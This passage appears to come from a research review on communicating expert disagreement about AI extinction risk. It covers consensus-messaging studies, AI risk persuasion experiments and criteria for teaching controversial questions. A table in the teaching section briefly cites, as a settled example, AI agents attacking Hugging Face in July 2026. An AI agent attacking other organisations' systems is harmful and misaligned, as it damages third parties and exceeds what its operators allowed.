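### What disagreement does to trust

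Presenters may worry that showing disagreement will make the public trust experts less. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 68 experiments from 48 publications, with 38,947 participants in all, and divided the uncertainty in the messages into four kinds.

| Kind | How it might sound in a report on AI | Effects in the experiments |
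|---|---|---|
| Deficient (a known gap) | "Nobody has tested a system this capable" | Mixed |
| Technical (a range or probability) | "Between 1% and 25%" | Positive or none |
| Consensus (disagreement) | "Other researchers think this is far-fetched" | Negative or none |
| Scientific (knowledge may always change) | "Future findings could overturn this" | Mixed, from few studies |

Gustafson and Rice count an effect as negative if people believed a message less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow its advice. They list 17 publications in which disagreement had negative effects, and say that none found positive ones.

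Their summary table lists exceptions to both results. In a 2006 experiment on electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's opinion of the state of scientific knowledge. In 1995 experiments on chemical hazards, ranges increased trust in the experts but made them seem less expert. The table also includes a set of experiments in which disagreement made journalists seem less biased, a useful finding for an editor who fears being accused of taking sides.

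For AI, the kind of negative effect the experiments found matters more. Seven of the 17 publications recorded a drop only in certainty, either the readers' own or the certainty they attributed to scientists. Only four recorded a loss of credibility. Lower certainty is a bad outcome when the subject is vaccines and autism, but a reader who becomes less certain after learning that AI experts disagree has understood the message correctly.

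Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also suggest that people lose little trust when they see experts disagree. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and found that disagreement made attitudes slightly less favourable, by 0.12 standard deviations, but had no effect on credibility. Technical uncertainty, such as a range around an estimate, lowered attitudes by a similar amount, 0.15, so ranges may not be as harmless as Gustafson and Rice's review implies.

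Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, found no overall effect on trust in the source across 28 studies of uncertainty in general, and no significant effect in 23 of them. However, most of the studies used invented communicators, so they are weak evidence of how people react to a well-known scientist or an AI company they already dislike.

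An average effect near zero can also mask shifts in opposite directions. Gustafson and Rice describe experiments in which Aklin and Urpelainen told people that various shares of experts, such as 60%, 80% or 98%, agreed about an environmental policy. Higher reported agreement increased support among people who trusted scientists and reduced it among those who didn't, perhaps because near-unanimity looked like collusion. In another experiment, reading about scientific disagreement over vaccine safety strengthened the existing views of both supporters and opponents of vaccines. A chart of AI forecasts could have a similar effect if worried readers notice the high estimates and sceptics notice that the experts disagree.

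The effect may also depend on the subject. In *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) tested all four kinds of uncertainty on 2,214 people. Disagreement did some harm in messages about climate change, but none in those about labels on genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery.

### How people explain expert disagreement

People may react differently to a dispute depending on what they think caused it. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, asked Americans about disputes over 56 forecasts in seven fields, including the economy, health and terrorism. People who had little education or said they knew little about a topic were the most likely to blame incompetent experts. Those who said they knew more tended to blame bias from money or ideology. The most educated and cognitively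 able were the most likely to think the world is too complex and random to predict.

These are correlations, so they don't show that more education would make anyone more charitable towards experts. *Why do scientists disagree?* (Dieckmann and Johnson, 2019) mentions a study in which educated Finns mostly attributed disputes about food additives to self-interest.

Each explanation partly fits the disagreement about AI. Some survey respondents had hardly thought about the question, companies and critics have interests that could bias them, and there are no past AI catastrophes to count. But laziness and misunderstanding did not seem to explain the gap in the 2023 collaboration. A presenter who says only "experts disagree" leaves the audience to choose an explanation, and many people will probably choose incompetence or bias.

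Explaining why experts disagree should help, but the evidence for this is indirect. Gustafson and Rice include a study of earthquake risk in which people trusted scientists more when a risk estimate came with an explanation of its limits. They also cite research in which people who saw science as a continuing debate reacted better to uncertainty about climate change than people who saw it as a search for absolute truths. Explaining how scientists argue might have the same benefit, but those people held their views of science before the experiment. Neither study compared reactions to the same dispute with and without the reasons for it.

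The reasons given for a disagreement should be specific enough for a reader to examine. A presenter could say, "The two groups expect fairly similar things in the next few years. They disagree about how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and whether society would react in time." This makes both sides sound like they have thought about the problem. The presenter should still mention the speakers' interests, because an audience that discovers them later may decide that the explanation was meant to hide them.

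### The dispute over consensus messages

Climate campaigners have often told people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. In 2015 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and three colleagues published an influential experiment on such consensus messages. They proposed that knowing about scientific agreement is a "gateway belief". On this theory, people who learn that scientists agree become more convinced that climate change is real, caused by humans and worrying, and these beliefs then make them more supportive of action.

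The researchers randomly divided 1,104 people into 11 groups. Ten groups saw a version of the message, and the control group read unrelated news. Everyone answered the same questions before and after. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points more than the unrelated news did. The researchers also reported that changes in those estimates were correlated with changes in people's own beliefs, which were in turn correlated with changes in support for action.

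Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalysed the data and objected that the published averages for beliefs and support had mixed the control group with everyone else. When he separated them, support for action had risen only 2.1 points more on a 101-point scale among people who saw the message than in the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The difference in belief that climate change is happening was also small enough to be due to chance. The message group had slightly larger increases in worry and belief in human causes, and these differences were statistically significant.

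Kahan also criticised the statistical model. The experimenters chose at random who saw the message, so they could show that it changed people's estimates of agreement. They didn't randomly change anyone's worry or beliefs directly, so the later links in the chain could be correlations rather than causal effects.

The experimenters replied that a message can affect support by changing intermediate beliefs, even if the total effect is too small to detect. They also repeated the experiment with about six times as many people and found statistically significant effects on every measure, including support for action. Kahan thought this proved little, since a large enough sample can make a trivial difference significant.

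Each side was partly right, because the 2015 data neither established an effect on support nor ruled out a modest one. The original control group had only about 100 people, and based on Kahan's figures, the true effect on support could plausibly have been between slightly below zero and almost five points. A larger sample was the right way to find out whether the effect exists, but not whether it is big enough to matter.

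Later research mostly finds that consensus messages change what people think experts believe much more than they change people's own views. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022), a meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines, estimates that a single message raises perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the facts by 0.12. If we compared a random person who had seen the message with one who hadn't, the first would give the higher estimate of expert agreement about 65% of the time, but would believe the facts more strongly only about 53% of the time.

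The effect on support for action is less certain. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports small changes in belief and worry among more than 10,000 people, but no direct effect on support. Rode, Remshard and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model*, combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found that the messages increased support through the chain of beliefs. Van der Linden is one of the authors, so a replication by a team with no stake in the theory would be useful.

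Stated support may not lead people to act, either. ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy* describes an experiment with 13,000 Americans in which the most successful messages combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates. These messages changed beliefs but didn't increase donations to environmental causes. The change in belief may also fade. In a 2016 experiment that Kahan cites, a consensus message made people more confident that humans cause climate change, but the effect was no longer detectable six months later.

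Kahan also mentions experiments in which the message backfired among some American conservatives. The 27-country test found no such polarisation. The message worked best there among people who began with a less accurate idea of the consensus, including those on the political right and those with little trust in climate scientists.

In *Learning from and about scientists*, an experiment with 2,545 people, a consensus message also made climate scientists seem more credible, especially more skilled. This gain in credibility accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief. A presenter who exaggerates agreement about AI would therefore also credit the experts with skill they may not have.

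### Which statements about AI could use this form

Consensus messages can also influence opinion on AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which such messages indirectly increased support for AI research by making people think scientists agreed. This shows only that consensus messages can persuade people, and they could do so even if the claimed agreement were false.

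An honest consensus message needs a defined group of experts, a precise claim, and a large enough share in agreement that the survey's likely biases wouldn't change the conclusion. The next table extends the earlier calculation about non-response in AI Impacts' 2024 survey to three more results. It again assumes that people who hold a view were two or three times as likely to reply as people who don't.

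| Researchers' view | Share in the survey | If twice as likely to reply | If three times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's help in spreading false information deserves substantial or extreme concern | 83% | 71% | 62% |
| The chance of extinction or similar disempowerment is at least 1% | At least 75% | 60% | 50% |
| There should be more AI safety research | 72% | 56% | 46% |
| The chance of extinction or similar disempowerment is at least 10% | 51% | 34% | 26% |

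A share of 97% would still be about 92% in the last column, so agreement would remain overwhelming even with a large bias. Agreement on the statements about AI is less secure. The first statement comes closest, because it would keep a majority after a threefold bias. A presenter could also say that most respondents wanted more safety research, if the same sentence gives the response rate.

The second statement, "Three in four AI researchers see a risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment", could be true and still mislead, because it leaves out that an answer of 1% was enough to count. Someone may write 1% to mean "almost certainly not". The presenter should include the threshold and add that only about half gave 10% or more. The 51% in the fourth statement is not a consensus.

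Where no survey exists, Climate Matters' *What is the Impact of Consensus Messages in Germany?* suggests asking experts how much their field agrees. For AI, their answers could be very misleading. An attendee at the existential-security summit, where every published answer was at least 5%, might sincerely report much more agreement about the danger than a survey of conference authors would find.

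Even an accurate statement of expert agreement about AI may persuade fewer people than a similar statement about climate would. Johnston and Ballard (2016), in *Economists and public opinion*, showed Americans how economists' opinions were distributed on five policy issues. People's opinions changed by a small to moderate amount, and changed more when the researchers attributed the same consensus to ordinary people. On the more symbolic issues, people used their trust or distrust of economists to reinforce what they already thought. A presenter who reports that most AI researchers want more safety research should expect some listeners to ask why they should trust AI researchers.

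## What experiments with AI risk messages have found

Campaigners often cite expert opinion to persuade the public that AI is dangerous. AI Impacts tested eleven arguments for AI risk, and the appeal to expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates of the risk.

### Short arguments, with and without objections

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, with 500 in the largest. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated it out of five, and estimated the likelihood again.

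In AI Impacts' first poll, which presented each argument with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. In the largest poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments explain the reversal. That is plausible, but it compared separate polls and didn't randomly assign people to see the counterarguments.

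The evidence for the fall is also stronger than the evidence for the rise. If people who change their answers were equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 21 falls to 7 rises would occur about one time in eighty. A split as uneven as the one in the largest poll, which had roughly 100 rises and 75 falls, would occur about one time in fourteen.

The answer format strongly affected people's estimates. Those who used a slider changed their estimates far more often, in both directions, than those who typed a number or pressed a button. Some slider users had probably failed to find their earlier position again. People who pressed a button gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers look normal.

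One of the eleven arguments AI Impacts presented for thinking that AI threatens humanity was a dummy, which said that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the least effective at raising their estimates. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that people have followed an argument.

The argument from expert opinion may have come last because people moved towards the experts' number, as one reader of the results suggested. The argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, and the median participant had started at 11%. Someone who drops from 20% to 10% on learning that experts say 5% has understood the message and taken it seriously, but in this poll her answer counts against the argument.

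Distrust is another possible reason. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, a survey of Americans, respondents viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists. The ranking may also be due to chance. AI Impacts itself calls the exercise "small and scrappy". With 500 people and eleven arguments, about 45 people read each argument and about 16 of them changed their answer.

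### An hour with one speaker

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares of MIRI. He spent 13 minutes summarising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Among other objections, Kestin said that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to interpret human goals. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

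In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compared the survey answers of 89 attendees before and after the event. Attendees chose among seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

The change in the median makes the event sound more persuasive than it was, because the median could only jump from the midpoint of one range to the next. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject choosing a higher range and none a lower one. Among ten self-described experts, none chose a higher range and two chose a lower one.

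The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, which limits how widely the result applies. People who think the idea absurd probably stayed at home, and if they had come, the talk might have left them unmoved or even less worried. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, so nobody knows how they reacted.

The survey also had no control group, so it is hard to say what caused the change. Careless answering can't explain why 29 people raised their answers and 6 lowered them, because it would have moved similar numbers in each direction. But the attendees had just spent an hour with a speaker whose opinion they knew, in a room where most people shared it. Some may have raised their answers to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. If the organisers had sent a random half of the audience to an equally able sceptic, and that half had moved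 down by six points, the result would show that audiences move towards whoever is speaking.

The share of attendees who were "very" or "completely" confident in their answer rose from 17% to 28%. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity. But attendees who learned how widely experts disagree might reasonably have become less confident. The survey didn't ask what attendees thought other experts believed.

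Specialists seem harder to persuade. Field randomly assigned each AI expert in his 2025 survey one of four texts to read. Three were warnings, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a Wired article on preventing the misuse of AI. The experts rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

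His respondents' written comments reveal more than their ratings. One objected that the text extrapolated naively from a graph. Fair or not, this objection shows that the reader had noticed what the argument depended on.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Many critics of extinction warnings say that such warnings distract people from AI's existing harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content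 but not in tone.

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment people who read them also thought AI slightly more capable of causing such harms. Every group in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

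In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, rating them 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference was not quite statistically significant. The third experiment, which had more participants, found no such difference. On balance, the evidence suggests that reading a few headlines about existential risk does not distract people from present harms, at least in the minutes afterward.

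These scales let people rate both dangers as high as they like, but an editor with one front page or a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. To test the critics' claim about institutions, researchers would have to follow budgets and news coverage over several years.

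### Rejecting the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans and found that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample whether they agreed and why, and sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed.

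| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |

Many of those who put other problems first named climate change, which the statement leaves out. Younger people gave this kind of answer more often than older people (43% versus 28%). Some who ruled out extinction still saw other dangers in AI.

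Disagreement with the statement is therefore a poor measure of disbelief in the risk, since a student may give AI extinction a 5% chance and still refuse to rank it with nuclear war. Agreement is also hard to interpret. Kestin and Soares used the same sentence at Harvard, where agreement rose from 93% to 96%, but it is unclear whether the people who came to agree had changed their view of the danger itself or of how it ranks against other dangers.

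The comments may not show why people held their opinions, because people don't always know their reasons and may make one up when asked. The statement also prompts readers to compare AI with other risks, so a sentence about AI alone would probably have drawn different objections.

### Messages chosen to mobilise

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, conclude that campaigners should talk to the public about topics other than extinction. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from a list of 18, and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average of the six themes, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

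A ranking of this kind doesn't show whether any message works, since the top message might persuade nobody to act and the bottom one might still persuade many people. Each theme also had only three messages, and one unpopular sentence about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues openly aim to mobilise people so that politicians feel pressure to regulate AI. That is a legitimate aim for a campaign, but it leads to advice that a teacher or public body can't follow when trying to convey how large a risk is. They recommend vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be", even though they note that news of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots may make such deaths seem more common than they are.

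People's stated intentions are also a weak guide to what they do. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. About 43% said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but about 3% did. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, an experiment with 993 people, information that unrestricted AI tools could harm children's quantitative skills changed beliefs by 0.43 standard deviations but had almost no effect on demand for the tools.

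Battiston and colleagues also tested a balanced message, which matters more to teachers and reporters. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. So a text that gives both sides can still push readers in one direction. But the balanced statement also included promises of both kinds of policy, so readers may have been responding to those promises rather than to the description of the future.

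### Experiments that vary what experts think

No experiment published by early October 2026 appears to have varied how much agreement among experts it reported about AI risks and then measured what the audience believed, though several come close.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* measured how much people thought scientists agreed. But its messages were about beneficial uses of AI, where a presenter doesn't have to explain a deep division among experts.

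UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied the date in an expert forecast. In March 2024 they told three groups of Americans that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. A fourth group read no date. The dates barely changed the 2,440 participants' expectations about when jobs would go, or their support for policies such as retraining. Only the 2060 date clearly increased worry about losing work, perhaps because it was the easiest to believe, though Menon and Zhang didn't test how credible people found the experts.

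In another randomised experiment, Americans and Japanese did revise their views of AI's effect on employment after reading an expert estimate of the share of jobs it could replace. As in the first experiment, the information was about jobs, and participants weren't told that other experts disagreed.

In an April 2026 experiment, Zhang (2026, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*) gave 635 Chinese adults information about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and AI itself. Zhang measured trust, fear and how credible the information seemed. This kind of comparison can show whom people believe, but not whether they know how many experts hold a view.

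For now, presenters who want to know how audiences react when experts disagree have to rely on research about climate change, vaccines and economics.

### Worry and understanding

Most researchers in this area count a message as successful if it makes people more worried or more willing to act. For example, *Effective AI Outreach*, a study of 100 people, calls its short explainers successful because they increased concern and support for regulation. Hardly anyone has tested whether audiences learned what experts think or how good the evidence is. Battiston and colleagues asked a factual question about how language models work, and only 24% of people answered it correctly. But they asked it before people read the statements, so the result doesn't show whether people learned anything from them.

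Worry and understanding can move in opposite directions. Suppose half of an audience starts with an estimate of 2% and half with 40%, and a lecturer explains that the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey was 10%. If everyone moves halfway towards 10%, the first group rises to 6% and the second falls to 25%, so the average falls from 21% to 15.5%. A campaigner trying to raise concern would call the lecture a failure, although everyone had listened and responded sensibly.

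People can come to understand expert disagreement without changing their own estimates of the risk. A student who has good reasons for her estimate may keep it after learning that half the researchers disagree with her. Another student may go from 1% to 30% after watching a frightening film and become convinced that all experts share his fear. The usual method of asking for people's estimates before and after would show an effect only on the second student, who now knows less than he did about what experts think.

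### A trial that would measure understanding

A better trial could use AI Impacts' 2024 survey, because the correct answers to questions about it are known. Researchers would invite people to a study of science news without mentioning AI, so that interest in the subject didn't decide who took part. Every participant would read a short article giving the survey's question, its response rate and the median answer of 10%. The articles would differ in whether they also included:

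- the spread of the answers
- a description of the evidence, including the lack of past cases
- quotations from two opposed experts

The researchers would randomly assign participants to one of eight versions, covering every combination of the three items. Half the participants would see each item, so everyone's answers would count in all three comparisons. The trial would need about 780 people, 390 with each item and 390 without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A separate group would read an article about AI that contained no forecast, to show what people believe beforehand.

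Afterwards, participants would estimate how many of every 100 researchers who replied had put the risk at 10% or more. The correct answer is 51, so an answer of 90 would be wrong by 39, regardless of the participant's own views on AI. Participants would also choose the main basis for the forecasts from three options: records of past cases, a tested theory, or argument and judgement. Another question would check whether they had taken weak evidence to mean a small risk.

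People can pass such a test by remembering a sentence, so the researchers should also show participants an unfamiliar headline, such as "Experts see 10% chance of AI catastrophe", and ask what they would need to know before relying on it. Good answers would mention the date, the definition of catastrophe or the range of opinion. Participants would also give the best reason they could for a high forecast and for a low one. Markers who didn't know which article each person had read would score the replies.

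The trial should still record people's own estimates and how worried they are. If one version of the article changes their estimates without improving their answers about the experts or the evidence, something else in it is persuading them, perhaps its tone or one of the quotations. Everyone should take the test again a month later. If a third didn't return, the researchers would need to start with about 1,170 people in the eight main groups.

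The question about what the forecasts are based on is the hardest to mark fairly, because experts disagree about the answer. One worried researcher and one sceptic should agree on the answers before the trial begins, and the organisers should drop any question on which the two disagree.

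## Teaching the disagreement in schools and universities

A teacher explaining the dispute about AI risk must first decide which claims to teach as fact and which to leave for students to judge. Philosophers of education call teaching directive if the teacher intends to persuade students that a claim is true or false, and non-directive if she intends not to. A mathematics teacher teaches directively that 2 + 2 = 4, while a religious studies teacher may explain the arguments for and against God's existence without pushing her class towards either side.

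### Which questions to teach as open

Under the epistemic criterion, a teacher should treat a question as open only if reason and evidence don't settle it. The philosopher Robert Dearden proposed this rule in 1981, calling an issue controversial if people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason" (quoted in Anders and Shudak, *Criteria for Controversy*, 2016). Michael Hand defended the rule in 2008, arguing that the central aim of education is to make students rational. He thinks that if a teacher stays neutral on everything people dispute, students will conclude that agreement, rather than evidence, is the proper reason to believe something.

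Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, accepts a limited version of the rule but not this argument for it. He agrees with two of Hand's critics, Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith, that a mathematics teacher who sets a problem without giving the answer doesn't lead students to think there is none. He argues instead from the harm that ignorance can do. If only doctors knew that smoking causes cancer, they would wrong a smoker by never telling him because he hadn't asked. Teachers likewise have a duty to pass on what is known when being wrong about it would seriously harm students. Being wrong about extinction could be that harmful, but Tillson's argument applies only to what is known, so it doesn't allow a worried teacher to teach her own forecast as fact, or a sceptical one to teach that the danger is imaginary.

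The main difficulty with the epistemic criterion is that someone has to judge what the evidence settles, and teachers often can't. Anders and Shudak propose that teachers instead treat an issue as open if experts dispute it and it matters in students' lives. This is easier to apply, but a school must still decide who counts as an expert, and experts can agree even when the evidence is weak. Hand has continued to defend the epistemic criterion, most recently in *Revisited* (2026), where he answers critics who raise what he calls the "value worry".

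A simpler rule, the behavioural criterion, treats a question as open whenever a number of people disagree about it. Teachers can apply it without expertise, but Dearden objected that it would make the shape of the Earth an open question if enough people denied that it is round. The education researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy prefer a narrower test for political questions, which treats a question as open only if it has a real place in public decisions, such as on ballots, in courts or in party programmes. This rules out questions raised only by a few cranks, though a well-organised campaign against sound science could still pass. The behavioural criterion can also miss open questions that few people discuss. In 2010 hardly anyone outside a small circle argued about whether AI would wipe out humanity, but the evidence hadn't settled the matter.

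Under the political criterion, a teacher should leave a moral question open only if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equality and freedom, don't answer it. She may teach that racism is wrong but not that one party's tax policy is right. The criterion has some appeal because the state makes children attend school and shouldn't use their attendance to win them over to a party. Hand objects that schools should equip students to assess public values, not instil them uncritically. Anders and Shudak give the example of divorce, which society once condemned as a threat to the family and now largely accepts. A school that followed the political criterion would have taught first that divorce is wrong and later that it is acceptable. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, also rejects limiting what schools teach to what politically reasonable citizens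 can accept.

The table applies the three rules to a settled claim about AI, an open one and one about values.

| Claim | Epistemic criterion | Behavioural criterion | Political criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | Settled | Settled, unless many people start to deny it | Doesn't apply |
| AI will cause human extinction by 2100 | Open | Open | Doesn't apply |
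| Governments should slow AI development even if new medicines arrive later | Open | Open | Open |

At present the epistemic and behavioural criteria give the same answers. They would differ if OpenAI's admirers began to claim that someone had staged the attack, because the behavioural criterion would require teachers to treat the attack itself as doubtful. The political criterion covers only moral questions, so it can't help with forecasts. It settles some moral questions, such as whether an employer may use software that rejects applicants because of their race. The epistemic criterion is the best of the three for factual claims, and a teacher who can't judge the evidence can use expert disagreement as a rough guide.

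Teachers can present extinction from AI as an open question and still correct false statements about it. A student may reasonably put the chance at 1% or at 20%, but if he writes that scientists have proved AI will kill everyone, his teacher should tell him that is wrong.

Dearden also sorted controversies by their cause. People may lack evidence, weigh the same considerations differently, disagree about which considerations are relevant, or see the world in different ways. The dispute about AI involves all of these. For example, two people who both put the risk at 5% may disagree about whether new medicines justify that risk. More evidence could eventually settle what AI systems do, but students can't decide from evidence alone how much risk to accept in exchange for a cure.

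### False balance in climate lessons

Climate change shows how teachers can mishandle a settled question that the public disputes. In *Climate confusion among U.S. teachers*, Plutzer, McCaffrey and colleagues report a survey of 1,500 science teachers in public middle and high schools across all 50 US states during the 2014–15 school year. About three in four spent at least an hour on recent global warming. Of those, 54% emphasised only the scientific consensus that humans are the main cause, 10% emphasised only that many scientists think the causes are natural, 31% emphasised both, and 5% emphasised neither.

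The full report on the survey, Plutzer, Hannah and colleagues' *Mixed Messages* (2016), gives a response rate of 37% and describes how the teachers handled controversy. About 27% said they had given equal time to views that raise doubt about human responsibility for climate change, and 47% had let students discuss the controversy without taking a position themselves. Only 8% had cut off discussion on the grounds that climate scepticism lacks good scientific support.

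Lack of knowledge seems to be a more important reason than outside pressure. Only 4.4% of teachers reported pressure not to teach climate change, and slightly more reported pressure to teach it. But fewer than half had received any formal teaching on climate science at college. Only 30% of middle-school and 45% of high-school teachers correctly answered that 81–100% of climate scientists think humans are mostly responsible for global warming. Even among teachers who themselves blamed humans, barely half did. A teacher who thinks a quarter of climate scientists disagree may sincerely believe that fairness requires presenting both sides.

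Teachers' political outlook was a better predictor of how they taught than any measure of their education or knowledge. Teachers who leaned towards the view that government shouldn't protect people from themselves were the most willing to teach "both sides". Plutzer and colleagues therefore doubt that more science training alone would change such lessons. The survey found correlations, which don't prove causation. It relied on teachers' own accounts and didn't measure what their students came to believe.

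Teachers can accurately tell students that experts disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI. But so many science teachers misjudged the consensus on climate change, where agreement is overwhelming, that schools can't assume teachers know how expert opinion on AI is divided. Lesson materials should give them the actual figures.

### Structured academic controversy

A teacher who has found an open question still needs a way to teach it. In a structured academic controversy, students argue for a position, then for its opposite, and finally write a joint judgement. Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000), in *Constructive Controversy*, who use the method in all their own classes, describe how it works. The teacher divides the class into groups of four and each group into two pairs, and assigns one pair the case for a claim and the other the case against. They then follow five steps:

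1. Each pair researches its position and prepares the best case for it.
2. The pairs present their cases in turn, while the other pair listens and takes notes.
3. They discuss the issue freely, question each other's evidence and answer attacks.
4. They switch sides, and each pair argues for the position it has just opposed.
5. All four drop their assigned positions and write a report that draws on the best evidence and reasoning from both sides.

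Each student then takes a test on both positions. The method differs from a debate mainly because students switch sides. In a debate, a judge picks a winner and nobody has to make the other side's case.

Johnson and colleagues did a meta-analysis of the available research. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better students did after a controversy than with three other methods.

| Compared with | Achievement | Motivation to learn more |
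|---|---|---|
| Groups that avoid disagreement and compromise quickly | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Debate | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Studying alone | 0.87 | 0.71 |

An advantage of 0.40 means that a random student from a controversy class would outscore a random student from a debate class about 61 times in 100. These are large benefits for a teaching method, but the people who reported them had developed and promoted the method. Smith, Johnson and Johnson found no such benefit in *Effects of controversy on learning in cooperative groups*, in which 36 engineering students studied hazardous waste and energy production for five days each. Achievement and attitudes were similar whether the groups argued or sought agreement, though such a small study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

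Johnson and colleagues write that any topic with at least two sides will do. That is bad advice for a question like whether vaccines cause autism. Giving two pairs equal time would make the sides look equally well supported, and half the class would have to spend part of the lesson making a false claim sound convincing. The teacher should apply the epistemic criterion first and use the method only if the question meets it.

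The final report can also cause trouble when the question is about a number. If one pair defends a forecast of 0.1% and the other defends 20%, the group may settle on 10% as a compromise, even though no evidence supports that figure. A teacher could instead ask the group to write down what both sides accept, where they still differ and what new fact would matter most. Groups should be free to report that they couldn't agree.

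### Diagrams that show unequal evidence

The education researcher Doug Lombardi and his colleagues developed a different exercise, the model-evidence link diagram. Students are given two rival explanations, for example that climate change is caused by greenhouse gases from human activity or by an increase in energy from the Sun. They read four short texts, each about one piece of evidence, and draw an arrow from each text to each explanation. The style of the arrow shows whether the evidence strongly supports the explanation, supports it, contradicts it or has nothing to do with it. Students then write reasons for some of their arrows and rate how plausible each explanation is.

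One of the climate texts explains that the Sun has become less active since 1970 while the Earth has continued to warm. A student who reads it carefully should draw an arrow marking it as contradicting the solar explanation. By the end, the student's arrows should show more support for human activity as the cause, even though the teacher has given both explanations the same space on the page.

Lombardi, Sinatra and Nussbaum tested the diagrams with American seventh-graders, who are about 12 or 13, and published the results in 2013. Students who used the diagrams found the scientific explanation more plausible afterwards and understood climate change better, and the gain in understanding was still there six months later. Students who did an ordinary climate activity showed no significant change. Because the two groups did different activities, we can't tell from the study how much of the benefit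 came from drawing arrows rather than from reading good evidence.

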